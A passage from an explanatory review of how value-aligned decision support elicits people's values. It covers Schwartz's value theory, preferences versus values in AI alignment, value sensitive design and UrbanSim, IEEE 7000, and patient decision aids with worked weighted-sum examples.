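# Value-aligned AI decision support: how users state the values behind a decision

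## What it means to state the values behind a decision

Value-aligned decision support is software that helps a person decide, or acts on the person's behalf, in keeping with what that person considers important in life. Researchers have built such systems for town planning, medicine, energy policy and everyday advice. All of them need a way for users to state what they consider important. The obvious methods, observing users' choices or having users tell the system what to do, miss much of this.

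A nurse who lives ten minutes from her parents accepts a better-paid job in another city. She may be ambitious, anxious about her lack of savings, or giving in to people who expected her to go. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show that putting career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. The same value can also lead to different choices. Care for family could keep the nurse at home, where she can drive her father to the hospital, or lead her to move if the higher salary would pay for a carer. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives a public example, in which one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community and another opposes it because the pollution is bad for the community.

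Suppose a second offer arrives, at a hospital near her parents, with the same higher pay but permanent night shifts, and she asks an assistant for advice. The record shows one earlier move to a better-paid job. If she moved for security, the new post looks good. If she moved out of ambition, it depends on whether the post is a step up, and if she gave in to pressure, the assistant should probably give the record very little weight. An instruction such as "look for jobs that pay more" settles this case, but only until something happens that she didn't foresee, such as her father falling ill. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that one prominent worry about autonomous systems is that people cannot foresee every situation such a system will meet. The assistant could work from her reasons for moving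 in cases that neither the record nor the instruction covers.

### Values, preferences, goals and instructions

From here on, a *value* means something a person considers important in life and treats as a reason for choosing, such as honesty, security or care for family. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten of the many scholarly definitions and finds disagreement over whether values are beliefs, principles or convictions, but broad agreement that they guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable.

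A *preference* ranks one option above another without saying why, as when the nurse prefers the city job. A *goal* is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, like paying off a loan by June. People can reach a goal, but nobody tries to "reach" fairness, though it guides what they do (a remark by the psychologist Kurt Lewin that Osman and d'Inverno quote). An *instruction* tells a system what to do, and it may serve any of these. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also treats instructions, preferences and values as separate targets for an AI system, and adds interests. The categories overlap somewhat, since the most influential theory of values describes them as very broad goals that carry over from one situation to the next.

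### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

That theory comes from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* derives ten basic values from three things every human group has to deal with: bodily needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the group's survival. On this account, people everywhere recognise all ten but rank them differently.

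The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, because one action can often serve both, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone who seeks personal success will often have to pass over chances to help others, while seeking success and seeking authority over people tend to reinforce each other. The table below lists the values in order around the circle, so the last row is next to the first.

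| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
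| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

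Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. The nurse's choice cuts across both oppositions, which may be why it feels hard.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is the standard instrument for measuring these values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait describes someone who wants to help the people around them, and another describes someone who hopes others will recognise their achievements, so respondents never have to name a value. The German social science institute GESIS documents the 21-item version that the European Social Survey has used since 2002. This version has three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other values.

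Analysts first average each person's ratings for each value, reversing the scale so that a higher number means the value matters more. To compare people, they then subtract each person's average across all the items, which gives centred scores. Suppose two respondents both score 5 on benevolence, but one rates nearly everything high and averages 5.2 overall, while the other averages 3.8. Their centred scores are −0.2 and 1.2, so benevolence stands out only for the second respondent. The ten centred scores together make a *value profile*, a record of how strongly a person holds each value on a list.

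With only two portraits per value, the short form has trouble separating neighbouring values. In the German sample that GESIS reports, achievement and power correlate at 0.98 and conformity and tradition at 0.92. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies of the same survey that could separate only seven of the ten values. The short form is therefore better at placing a person in a region of the circle than at distinguishing adjacent values. A newer 57-item version measures 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people, and it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

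AI research usually uses Schwartz's list of values, but there are others. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) compares six well-known models, including one with nine values and one with 36, and reports no general agreement on how many values there are or how to model them.

### From stated values to a recommendation

Getting from a person's values to a recommendation takes four steps: finding the relevant values, estimating how the person orders them, applying them to the options, and checking the result with the person. The first two steps follow *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023). That paper also combines many people's orderings into one for a whole society, which the nurse does not need because she is deciding for herself.

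Finding the relevant values partly means leaving others out. Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of values too broad for practical use, since not every value bears on every decision. Stimulation may not matter at all in the nurse's decision, while "being there when my father needs me" matters a great deal and fits only loosely under benevolence. *Value elicitation* is any procedure that finds out which values a person holds or how she ranks them. Its output can be a ranking, a profile, or a set of *value weights*, numbers for how much each consideration counts relative to the others in this decision.

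Applying the values is a separate job, and an easy one to overlook. With invented numbers, and each option scored from 0 to 10 on each value, the nurse's decision might look like this:

| | Weight | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for family | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Security | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| Achievement | 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 5.7 | 6.3 |

The system recommends staying, but the scores in the top row are right only if care for family means being nearby. If to her it means paying for a good carer, moving might score 8 and staying 5. With the same weights, the totals would then be 8.2 for moving and 4.8 for staying. A system can therefore have a person's priorities right and still recommend the wrong thing, because it has misread what one of her values means in this situation. Osman and d'Inverno found the same problem with fairness. In one volunteer community, fairness meant not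 asking for more help than one gives. That rule made no sense in a community supporting older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

The weighted total also assumes that she can trade her values against one another at a fixed rate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people always can. They describe a person as evaluating the options by each value separately, weighing the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then deciding. Sometimes the weighing does not settle which option is better. In their example, a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A single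 total would hide this, so the system should report that the person's values do not settle the choice.

Checking catches errors from all the earlier steps. If the nurse rejects the advice, the list of values may have been incomplete, or the system may have misjudged her priorities or scored an option wrongly. Liscio and colleagues recommend concrete questions, such as why she made a particular choice, over general ones about what she values. The check should cover the reasons as well as the answer, since a system can recommend the option her values favour (*decision alignment*) but justify it with values she does not hold (a failure of *reason alignment*).

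### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Most work on aligning AI relies on people's preferences alone. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. They gathered the papers by following citations to four works, most of which are about training models on human preferences, so the 82% probably overstates the share in the whole field. Still, the method at the centre of those works, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been the standard way to train chatbots. People compare two outputs, and developers train the model to produce more outputs like the ones people picked.

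A simple model of choice underlies this training. For the nurse's two options it reads

$$P(\text{move}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(\text{move}) - U(\text{stay}))}}$$

where $U$ is a number for how good an option is to her and $\beta$ says how reliably she picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she tosses a coin; as $\beta$ grows, she nearly always takes the option with the higher $U$. Given enough observed choices, a program can work backwards to values of $U$ that would explain them.

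Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that $U$ records only that a person prefers one option to another. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a model without the reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Edelman and colleagues add that preference data mix values with impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads, with no way to separate them. Collecting more comparisons does not obviously help. There are endless possible comparisons, and choosing ones that test whether someone values integrity, such as promises under pressure or truth against kindness, already requires some idea of what integrity is.

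There is a good, mostly practical case for using preferences. People's everyday choices provide evidence without a questionnaire, and comparing two options takes seconds. Preferences are also easier to check than values, because a model's prediction of the nurse's next choice is either right or wrong, while no single observation shows that she "really" values security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that learning them suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off. Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of systems that take values as plain text, since these can mistake a slogan for a value as easily as preference-based systems can mistake a habit for a preference.

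A defender of preferences can also compute $U$ from features such as closeness to family or chances of promotion. This is similar to the weighted table above, and it brings the two camps closer together. They still disagree about whether features can capture a notion like helpfulness, which depends on what the other person is trying to do, and whether everything can be combined into one sum.

Whether a system needs users' reasons as well as their past choices depends largely on how closely the next decision resembles those already recorded. Past choices are probably enough for choosing tonight's film. But people move city for work only a few times in a lifetime, under different circumstances each time, so their reasons provide most of the information for that decision.

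### Why people find their values hard to state

One obstacle to asking people for their reasons is that the influence of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious" (Schwartz, 2022). Schwartz writes that people become aware of their values when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. The nurse may never have thought about what she owes her parents until the offer came.

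Values are also abstract, and people associate different behaviour with the same value. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) found meaningful differences in the behaviours that students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom gave as examples of the same values. Priorities also shift with context. Liscio and colleagues mention people who generally put freedom above safety but reverse the order in a pandemic. Questions about values asked outside any concrete situation therefore tend to get incomplete and hypothetical answers.

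Some of what a person reports may not have existed before the question, which is one reason the same person can answer differently on another day. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that interaction with a system partly creates the preferences it seems to reveal. If so, whoever designs the questions has some influence over the answers. If the only test is whether the nurse got what she said she wanted, an assistant that talked her into wanting the city job would look as successful as one that found out she already wanted it.

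## Value sensitive design and the UrbanSim planning model

Designers decide most of the questions and information a system can present long before anyone uses it. Value sensitive design is a method for taking people's values into account in those early decisions. Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn developed it at the University of Washington from the late 1980s. One of its most ambitious applications is UrbanSim, a computer model of how cities grow, which planning agencies use to compare roads, rail lines and zoning rules. Researchers still use the method, for example in a 2026 study of OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts for its users.

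### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning use the word "value" broadly enough to cover friendship, clean air and morning tea. They divide a designer's work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigations, designers work out whom the system affects and what the values at stake mean. They study the people in the empirical investigations, and study or change the technology in the technical ones. Designers go back and forth between the three.

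Friedman's team applied this approach in an early project on browser cookies, the small files that let websites recognise returning visitors. They started from the ethics of research on human subjects and worked out what informed consent would require online. A site must disclose what a cookie may do, users must understand it, and they must be competent to agree, free from pressure and able to refuse. The team then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer versions against these criteria. Both browsers had improved since 1995, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained the harms or benefits of a particular one. So the researchers modified the Mozilla browser to list cookies in a sidebar as they arrived. Trying out the design led them to add minimal distraction as a criterion, because people who face constant requests for consent may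 agree without thinking.

The conceptual work also includes listing the stakeholders. *Direct stakeholders* use the system or its output. *Indirect stakeholders* use neither, but the system affects them. Kahn's group studied office screens that show a live view of the plaza outside as a substitute for a window. The office worker is a direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza, who appear on the screen without knowing it, are indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and found that more women than men worried about their privacy, a concern that interviews with office workers alone would have missed.

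To help designers notice what might be at stake, Friedman and her co-authors list 13 values that computer systems often affect: privacy, property, autonomy, informed consent, freedom from bias, welfare, trust, accountability, courtesy, calmness, a sense of identity, environmental sustainability and software that everyone can use. They call the list a heuristic, admit that some entries overlap, and name kindness, loyalty and humour among the many values they left out. The list is closer to a catalogue of things that software tends to damage, whereas Schwartz's ten values describe what people pursue in life generally.

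### How UrbanSim works

UrbanSim simulates a metropolitan region year by year over two or three decades. Separate component models represent households, employers, property developers and so on. Each year some households move and new ones arrive, and the household model assigns each a home at random, with probabilities that depend on the household and the available housing. Modellers estimate those probabilities from data on the region. A planner describes a *scenario*, a package of policies and investments such as a new rail line plus a limit on building at the urban edge, and compares its simulated results with those of other scenarios.

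The developers tested the model by giving it 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, running it to 1994, and comparing the predicted map of jobs with the real one. The correlation was 0.917, allowing predictions to be off by one cell on a grid of 150-metre squares. That is a good result, though probably less impressive than it looks, since many jobs in 1994 would have been where they were in 1980. Borning, in *The UrbanSim Project*, lists Detroit, Houston, Seattle and Salt Lake City as regions whose planning agencies used the model operationally.

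### Values for the system and values for the debate

People bring incompatible values to a dispute about a freeway. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn mention affordable housing, property rights, open space, short commutes, room for business expansion and minimal government intervention, among others. No simulation could promote all of these, and one that promoted only some would lose the trust of people who hold the others.

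The team's solution was to separate two kinds of values. *Explicitly supported values* are those the software itself should uphold, and the team committed to three: fairness, accountability and support for the democratic process. Fairness means that the model must not favour any group, policy or mode of transport. Accountability means that people can check whether the simulation reflects their values and judge how far to trust its output. *Stakeholder values* are the ones people argue about, such as open space or property rights. UrbanSim should neither favour nor exclude any of these in advance, and should let people assess each scenario by the values they care about.

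This separation affected the engineering. Some residents care strongly about being able to walk to places, and simulating walking requires a much finer map than simulating car traffic. On a coarse map, the model could compare driving times but could not distinguish walkable streets from unwalkable ones, so it would favour drivers even though nobody had decided that it should. The team therefore treated the finer map as a matter of fairness, while leaving the importance of walkability itself to the debate. For accountability, the developers published the source code and ran a set of tests on every new version. When a test failed, a real traffic light in the laboratory turned red, as did a copy on the project's website.

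Borning and his co-authors report that nobody had challenged the three commitments, and remark that it would be hard to find anyone in favour of a biased simulation. That is surely true, but people may still disagree about which simulations are biased, and the choice of results to display is an obvious source of disagreement.

### From a worry about sprawl to a number

UrbanSim presents its results through *indicators*, variables that each summarise one aspect of a simulated region, such as population density or the share of trips made by bus. To connect these indicators with what people care about, the team invited three organisations with different outlooks to publish their own pages inside the system. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes what each organisation chose.

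| Organisation | What concerns it | Indicators on its page |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group | Sprawl, which uses up farmland and oil and makes people depend on cars | Population density; fraction of population living in compact neighbourhoods |
| King County Benchmark Program, a government office | Whether the county is meeting its own planning policies | Land use indicators, each with the outcome the county wants |
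| Washington Association of Realtors, a business group | Enough land for housing | Population; number of households; acres of vacant developable land |

For the compact-neighbourhoods indicator, the environmental group had already turned its concern into a measurement. Northwest Environment Watch's *Sprawl and Smart Growth in Greater Seattle-Tacoma* (2002) counts a neighbourhood as compact if it has at least 12 residents per acre. The threshold comes from a comparison of 68 cities, in which people in less dense areas needed a car for nearly every trip, while public transport became cost-effective above the threshold. To measure density around a given spot, the analysts widened a circle until it held 500 people or covered 1,000 acres, then divided the number of people by the number of acres. At 12 residents per acre, 500 people fill a circle of about 42 acres, so a home is in effect in a compact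 neighbourhood if at least 500 people live within roughly 230 metres of it.

Census data show where people lived in the past. To find out where they might live in 2030 under a particular plan, the group needed a simulation, and UrbanSim had no such indicator. The developers wrote one after a partner organisation recommended it. With the group's threshold, the calculation for year $t$ is

$$F_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,d_{i,t}\ge 12} p_{i,t}}{\sum_i p_{i,t}}$$

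where $p_{i,t}$ is the number of residents the model places in cell $i$ and $d_{i,t}$ is the density, in people per acre, around that cell. To take invented figures, suppose the region has four million residents at the end of the simulation. A plan that puts 1.2 million of them in compact areas scores 30%, and a plan that puts one million there scores 25%. The user sees one percentage for the whole region. A link leads from the group's page to a technical page with the definition, advice on interpretation and the code that computes the figure.

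The group cares about farmland, emissions and whether people can walk to the shops, but the indicator on the screen measures only how closely people live together. The group concedes in its own report that isolated pockets of dense housing may do little for public transport.

The same report also shows that the choice of measure can make the region's record look better or worse. Someone defending the record would quote the rise in the share of residents living in compact neighbourhoods, from 21% to nearly 25% during the 1990s. A critic would point out that 55% of the region's population growth over the same decade took place in areas below the threshold. Both figures are correct. The share rose because the other 45% of growth was in compact neighbourhoods, well above the 21% of residents who lived there at the start.

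A tight limit on building at the urban edge could raise the share of people in compact neighbourhoods and reduce the acres of vacant developable land. The plan would then look good on the environmental group's page but appear to create a housing shortage on the realtors' page.

The team put this kind of advocacy on separate pages from the technical descriptions so that it wouldn't discredit the model. Some American states similarly mail voters a pamphlet with an official summary of each proposal followed by arguments for and against. *Informing public deliberation* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2005) had already named the balance between fairness and advocacy as one of the main design problems.

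### What the evaluation found

Friedman's team interviewed 20 Seattle residents for 90 minutes each. The participants worked through the three organisations' pages and the technical documentation, then judged each part and the whole system. Everyone who gave an opinion found the whole system useful for supporting diverse opinions, and 89% found it useful for the democratic process. Between 37% and 68% found the single pages useful for supporting diverse opinions. King County's page did as well as the whole system on the democratic process, with 90%, while the other two pages got 67% and 68%. Between 15% and 30% of participants, depending on the organisation, said it would be all right for one organisation's page to be the only information about indicators, compared with 55% for the complete system.

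People seem to accept advocacy more readily when they can see rival advocates and the technical background alongside it. But the 55% is only 11 of 20 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Some of the others complained that the public had no way to comment, or that less organised groups lacked access. One remembered a man who used to bring results from his own transport model to meetings, where nobody else had the expertise to question them.

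The designers had meant the technical documentation to be the descriptive part, separate from advocacy, yet 71% of participants considered it useful for advocating certain views. Their comments suggest that this is because people need facts to argue for any view.

Half the participants had postgraduate education, and the researchers wanted a more representative group next time. The interviews also were not part of a real planning decision. They measured whether people found the system legitimate and useful, but the study did not test whether people who had the indicators chose plans closer to their own values.

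By the team's count, the developers added 13 of UrbanSim's 54 indicators in response to the partner organisations' recommendations and to gaps they had found in their own classification. Eight of these concerned transport and four concerned environmental impacts, including greenhouse gas emissions.

### Objections and replies

That count also supports one of the main criticisms of the method, that designers' priorities get into a system without anyone noticing. Before the additions, 23 of UrbanSim's 41 indicators were about land use and real estate, and none were about environmental impact. The developers attribute the gap to technical obstacles, mainly the difficulty of connecting UrbanSim to a separate travel model, and there is no reason to doubt them. Still, the system at that point was much more useful to a realtor than to an environmentalist, even though its developers had expressly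 committed to fairness. The researchers had also picked the three partner organisations, preferring groups that had already published their views, and had written the first draft of all three pages.

Friedman and her colleagues answer that the method at least makes such choices visible. They published their rules for deciding which indicators to build next, which were meant partly to stop funding and convenience from dominating. Later versions of the method include an exercise in which designers separate their personal values from those of the project and its stakeholders. This probably helps with values the designers know they have, but it is not clear that it would have caught the missing emissions figures, which came from a software problem. That gap was noticed because a classification had an empty category and outsiders wanted the figures.

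Some researchers criticise the classification itself. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as lived experience*, object to the method's lists of values, its thin guidance on empirical tools and the order in which designers carry out the investigations. Designers who begin with a list are likely to interpret what people tell them as examples of the values on it. The critics want more room to discover values in people's own experience. Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues, in *The value of values*, similarly criticise work that starts from generic values or assumes that values stay constant. They describe three projects in which values emerged and changed while designers and participants worked together.

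An example from Friedman, Kahn and Borning supports the critics' point well, although they offer it as advice on interviewing. An older person dislikes a home video system that would keep relatives informed. When asked why, the person says the family can know that there are visitors, but not who they are. When asked why again, the person explains that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. "Privacy" is on the list of 13 values, but a designer who ticked it and switched the camera off would also have stopped the family from knowing that there were visitors, which the older person was happy with. The defenders can fairly reply that their method already recommends these "why" questions, and that the list is only a prompt. Unlike pure discovery, a list can also raise concerns that none of the participants would bring up. For example, office workers talking about their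 window screens might never mention the people in the plaza.

A harder complaint is that the method does not settle whose values should take priority. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that it defines values too broadly and vaguely, and mixes up moral values with stakeholders' preferences. If a wish for more parking and a claim to wheelchair access are both values, the method gives no reason to put access first. In practice, the UrbanSim team did give a reason. They refused to choose new indicators by majority vote, citing wheelchair access as an issue that has moral weight but affects only a minority. In a 2019 book, Friedman and David Hendry went further and committed the method to human well-being, justice and dignity.

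These commitments rule out some outcomes, but they don't decide between cheaper housing and open farmland, since supporters of either can appeal to human well-being. The UrbanSim team left such conflicts to the political process. Borning and colleagues write that the model depends on a legitimate democratic process and could not repair a flawed one. Another technique, value dams and flows, has designers drop any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then favour the remaining options that many people like. That seems workable for the features of an app, but it might leave no options in regional planning, where almost any plan has fierce opponents.

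### IEEE 7000 and Vienna's citizen portal

Value sensitive design leaves much to its users' judgement, which makes it hard for a company or a public authority to prove that it has followed the method. The engineers' association IEEE spent five years on a standard that organisations can follow and document their compliance with, and published it in 2021 as IEEE 7000. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. *Value-based engineering*, which grew out of work by Sarah Spiekermann in Vienna, turns the standard into a sequence of steps.

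A project team first describes the planned system, its context and everyone it might affect. The team then explores values by asking about the system from several ethical viewpoints. It asks what benefits and harms the system would bring to direct and indirect stakeholders (utilitarianism), how the system might affect people's character over time (virtue ethics), and which principles the system affects (duty ethics). It also asks questions drawn from the local culture. The team groups the answers under the values they concern, ranks the groups, and derives *ethical value requirements* from them, which can be technical or organisational. It then uses a risk analysis to turn these requirements into specifications for the software.

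In October 2024, the city government of Vienna announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, its online portal for residents, and publicised a workshop on the method. It was aiming for at least one certification under the standard. As an invented example of how the method might apply to such a portal, suppose a workshop participant points out that her elderly father has a neighbour fill in his forms, who then sees his medical details. The team records this under both privacy and independence. It sets a requirement that residents can let a helper complete a form without opening their whole record, and specifies a separate login for helpers with restricted access.

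Each link in that chain is written down, so an auditor or a critic can trace the login back to the daughter's remark. The approach also addresses part of the complaint about lists, since its principles call for studying the particular context instead of relying on generic values. But someone chose the schools of moral philosophy that its questions come from, and workshop participants who are asked about duties will presumably talk about them more than participants who aren't. The outcome also depends on who attends, since the father's problem gets into the specification only if he, his daughter or somebody like them is there.

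### One resident and one decision

Suppose a Seattle resident wants to compare two regional plans before a public meeting. She cares about both rents and farmland, but rents matter more to her this year because her daughter is looking for a flat. UrbanSim's indicators could show her that one plan provides more housing and the other preserves more land, but she has no way to tell the system that rents currently matter more to her, or why. Friedman and her colleagues acknowledge that information on these pages flows only one way for individual citizens. At the end of their interviews, they let participants try a commenting tool that allowed them to add photographs of street scenes, but comments addressed to other readers do not change how the system presents the plans.

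Davis (2008) designed the project's most individualized tool, described in *Engaging and Informing Citizens with Household Indicators*, for people who find regional averages abstract. It presents simulation results for a single household. This makes the consequences personal, but the resident would still have to weigh rents against farmland herself.

More thorough design work could not have supplied the missing weights, because designers mostly interview people other than those who later use the system, and even the same person's priorities may change before a particular plan comes up. Systems that keep learning after their release can also affect values that nobody foresaw during design. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel therefore propose that developers monitor AI systems for as long as they are in use and redesign them when unwanted effects appear. Monitoring would help with harms common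 to many users, but it would not show whether a particular resident currently puts rents before farmland.

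## Patient decision aids that ask what matters to the patient

Patient decision aids let users say how much each consideration matters to them in the decision at hand, which the Seattle resident had no way to do. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people facing a medical choice with more than one reasonable option, such as surgery or radiotherapy for an early cancer. Doctors cannot work out the best option from the clinical evidence alone, because it depends partly on what the patient cares about.

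The Cochrane Collaboration's review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 trials of these aids, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than patients who got usual care. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that was both informed and in line with their values, though the reviewers had only moderate confidence in that figure. These results are for whole decision aids, which consist mostly of medical information, so researchers have to test the questions about values separately to find out whether they help.

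### What the patient does

Patients usually read about the options and their likely effects before a decision aid asks what matters to them. In *Clarifying values*, Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013) looked at 61 exercises for working out what matters and found that 85% came after the information section. Some aids also include stories about other patients. In *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids*, one patient read four such stories in an aid about sciatica surgery and remarked that people have different reasons for having the operation or turning it down.

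The *values clarification* exercise comes next and helps the patient work out what matters to them in this decision. *Older Cancer Patients' User Experiences With Web-Based Health Information Tools* describes one for rectal cancer from Leiden University Medical Center. Patients first rate the importance of each possible treatment outcome on a four-point scale. They then compare ten pairs of scenarios, using a seven-point scale to show which scenario in each pair they would rather face. A scenario might combine a 65-in-100 chance of faecal incontinence with a stated chance of sexual problems.

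At the end of a decision aid, the patient usually says which option she is leaning towards, or takes the results to her doctor. In VOICE, a tool for older adults with advanced cancer, patients rank seven concerns, including independence, medical bills and living longer, according to *Perceptions of the Values and Outcomes to Improve Cancer Experiences (VOICE) tool*. VOICE then produces a summary for their conversation with the doctor, with suggested questions to ask about the concerns they ranked highest.

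Medical researchers use the word "values" broadly. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) applies it to anything that matters to a person and bears on a health decision, from religious beliefs to feelings about a side effect. In practice, most exercises ask about *attributes*, which are features of the treatments such as pain relief or recovery time. The resulting value weights show how much each attribute matters to a patient but leave out the patient's reasons, such as having a grandson to look after.

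### Four kinds of exercise

Witteman and colleagues list 13 methods. Four of them show the main differences.

| Exercise | What the patient does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists the advantages and disadvantages of each option, or marks the ones that matter | A list, sometimes with importance ratings |
| Rating scales | Rates the importance of each attribute separately | One rating per attribute |
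| Conjoint analysis | Compares imaginary treatments that differ in several attributes at once | Weights that a program infers from the answers |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | States how much each attribute matters | A score for how well each real option fits the answers |

Pros-and-cons exercises were the most common type in Fagerlin's review, at 46%. They are easy to understand and work on paper. But the review raises a concern from psychology that people who reason about pros and cons may concentrate on what is obvious and easy to put into words, which may not be what matters most to them. Most of that research concerns familiar or made-up choices, so it is unclear whether people deciding about cancer treatment do the same.

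Rating scales are just as simple, but patients can rate everything as very important. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, who rated statements about care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. These aims often conflict in serious illness, and a doctor who has to choose between aggressive treatment and comfort care learns almost nothing from identical ratings. Some ratings also had very little connection with the treatments patients said they would want.

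Conjoint analysis avoids the problem by asking patients to compare imaginary treatments, each better in some ways and worse in others, so they have to give something up. In the adaptive version, the program uses a patient's earlier answers to choose pairs of treatments that should be nearly equal in value to that patient, so it needs fewer questions.

Multicriteria decision analysis often starts with ordinary rating scales, but a program then combines the ratings with information about the treatments and shows the patient which option fits best.

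### The weighted sum

The usual measure of that fit is the weighted total from the nurse's decision. Suppose a patient is choosing between treatments A and B. Scores are out of 10 and higher is better, so a higher cost score means a cheaper treatment.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Weights, first try | Weights, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ease of recovery | 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
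| Cost | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the first set of weights, A comes out slightly ahead:

$$A = 0.5 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 5 = 6.4$$

$$B = 0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 7 = 6.3$$

With the second set, A falls to 5.8 and B rises to 6.6 only because the patient has moved a tenth of the total weight from relief to recovery.

A much smaller change in the weights would also switch the recommended treatment. If cost stays at 0.2, the two treatments tie when relief has a weight of about 0.49 and recovery about 0.31. A patient who divides 100 points as 50, 30 and 20 gets A, and one who divides them as 48, 32 and 20 gets B. People probably cannot tell 50 points of importance from 48.

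Patients' answers also change by more than that. Fagerlin and colleagues describe a study of men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within a few hours, almost all of them changed which attributes they said were affecting their decision, although they had already talked to a urologist and a radiation oncologist. A lead of 0.1 is therefore too small to justify telling a patient that A is the best match. A more useful aid would tell her that the treatments are nearly tied and that the answer depends on how she feels about recovery.

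In this total, as in the nurse's, a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. Researchers call this a *compensatory* rule. With the first set of weights, A's four-point lead on relief adds 2.0. Its five-point deficit on recovery subtracts 1.5 and its two-point deficit on cost subtracts another 0.4, which leaves A ahead by 0.1.

Some patients don't think this way, and may have good reasons. A man who lives alone might rule out any treatment that scores below 4 for recovery, because he could not look after himself afterwards. This rule is *non-compensatory*, so it eliminates A however well A relieves his symptoms. Giving recovery a weight of 0.4 happens to produce the right answer here, but with the same weights, a third treatment that scored 10 for relief, 3 for recovery and 10 for cost would total 7.2 and beat B, even though his rule excludes it. An aid for him would have to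 ask about his limits first and weigh only the remaining options.

Another problem with asking for weights directly is that "How important is cost?" is hard to answer without knowing how much the costs differ. Someone on a tight budget may say that cost is extremely important and still not care about a difference of £20. *Swing weighting* avoids this by asking about the change from the worst level of each attribute to the best. The patient gives 100 points to the change that matters most and rates the others against it. If she gives relief 100, recovery 60 and cost 40, dividing each by the total of 200 produces weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

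Conjoint analysis can find the same weights without asking about importance. Suppose she cannot choose between two equally expensive treatments, one scoring 9 for relief and 3 for recovery, the other scoring 6 for relief and 8 for recovery. She is treating three points of relief as worth five points of recovery, so her weights for relief and recovery are in the ratio 5 to 3. Real programs estimate the weights statistically from many such answers, because people are not perfectly consistent.

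### What the trials found

The 2021 meta-analysis by Witteman and colleagues covers 33 articles, which report trials of 43 values clarification methods. It included only randomized comparisons that isolated the method from the rest of the decision aid. The control groups got either no values clarification method or just a description of the options, perhaps with some encouragement to think about what mattered to them.

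The exercises reduced the share of choices that went against the patient's stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). About 25 people have to do an exercise for one of them to avoid such a choice. Only 11 of the 43 trials reported the numbers needed for this estimate.

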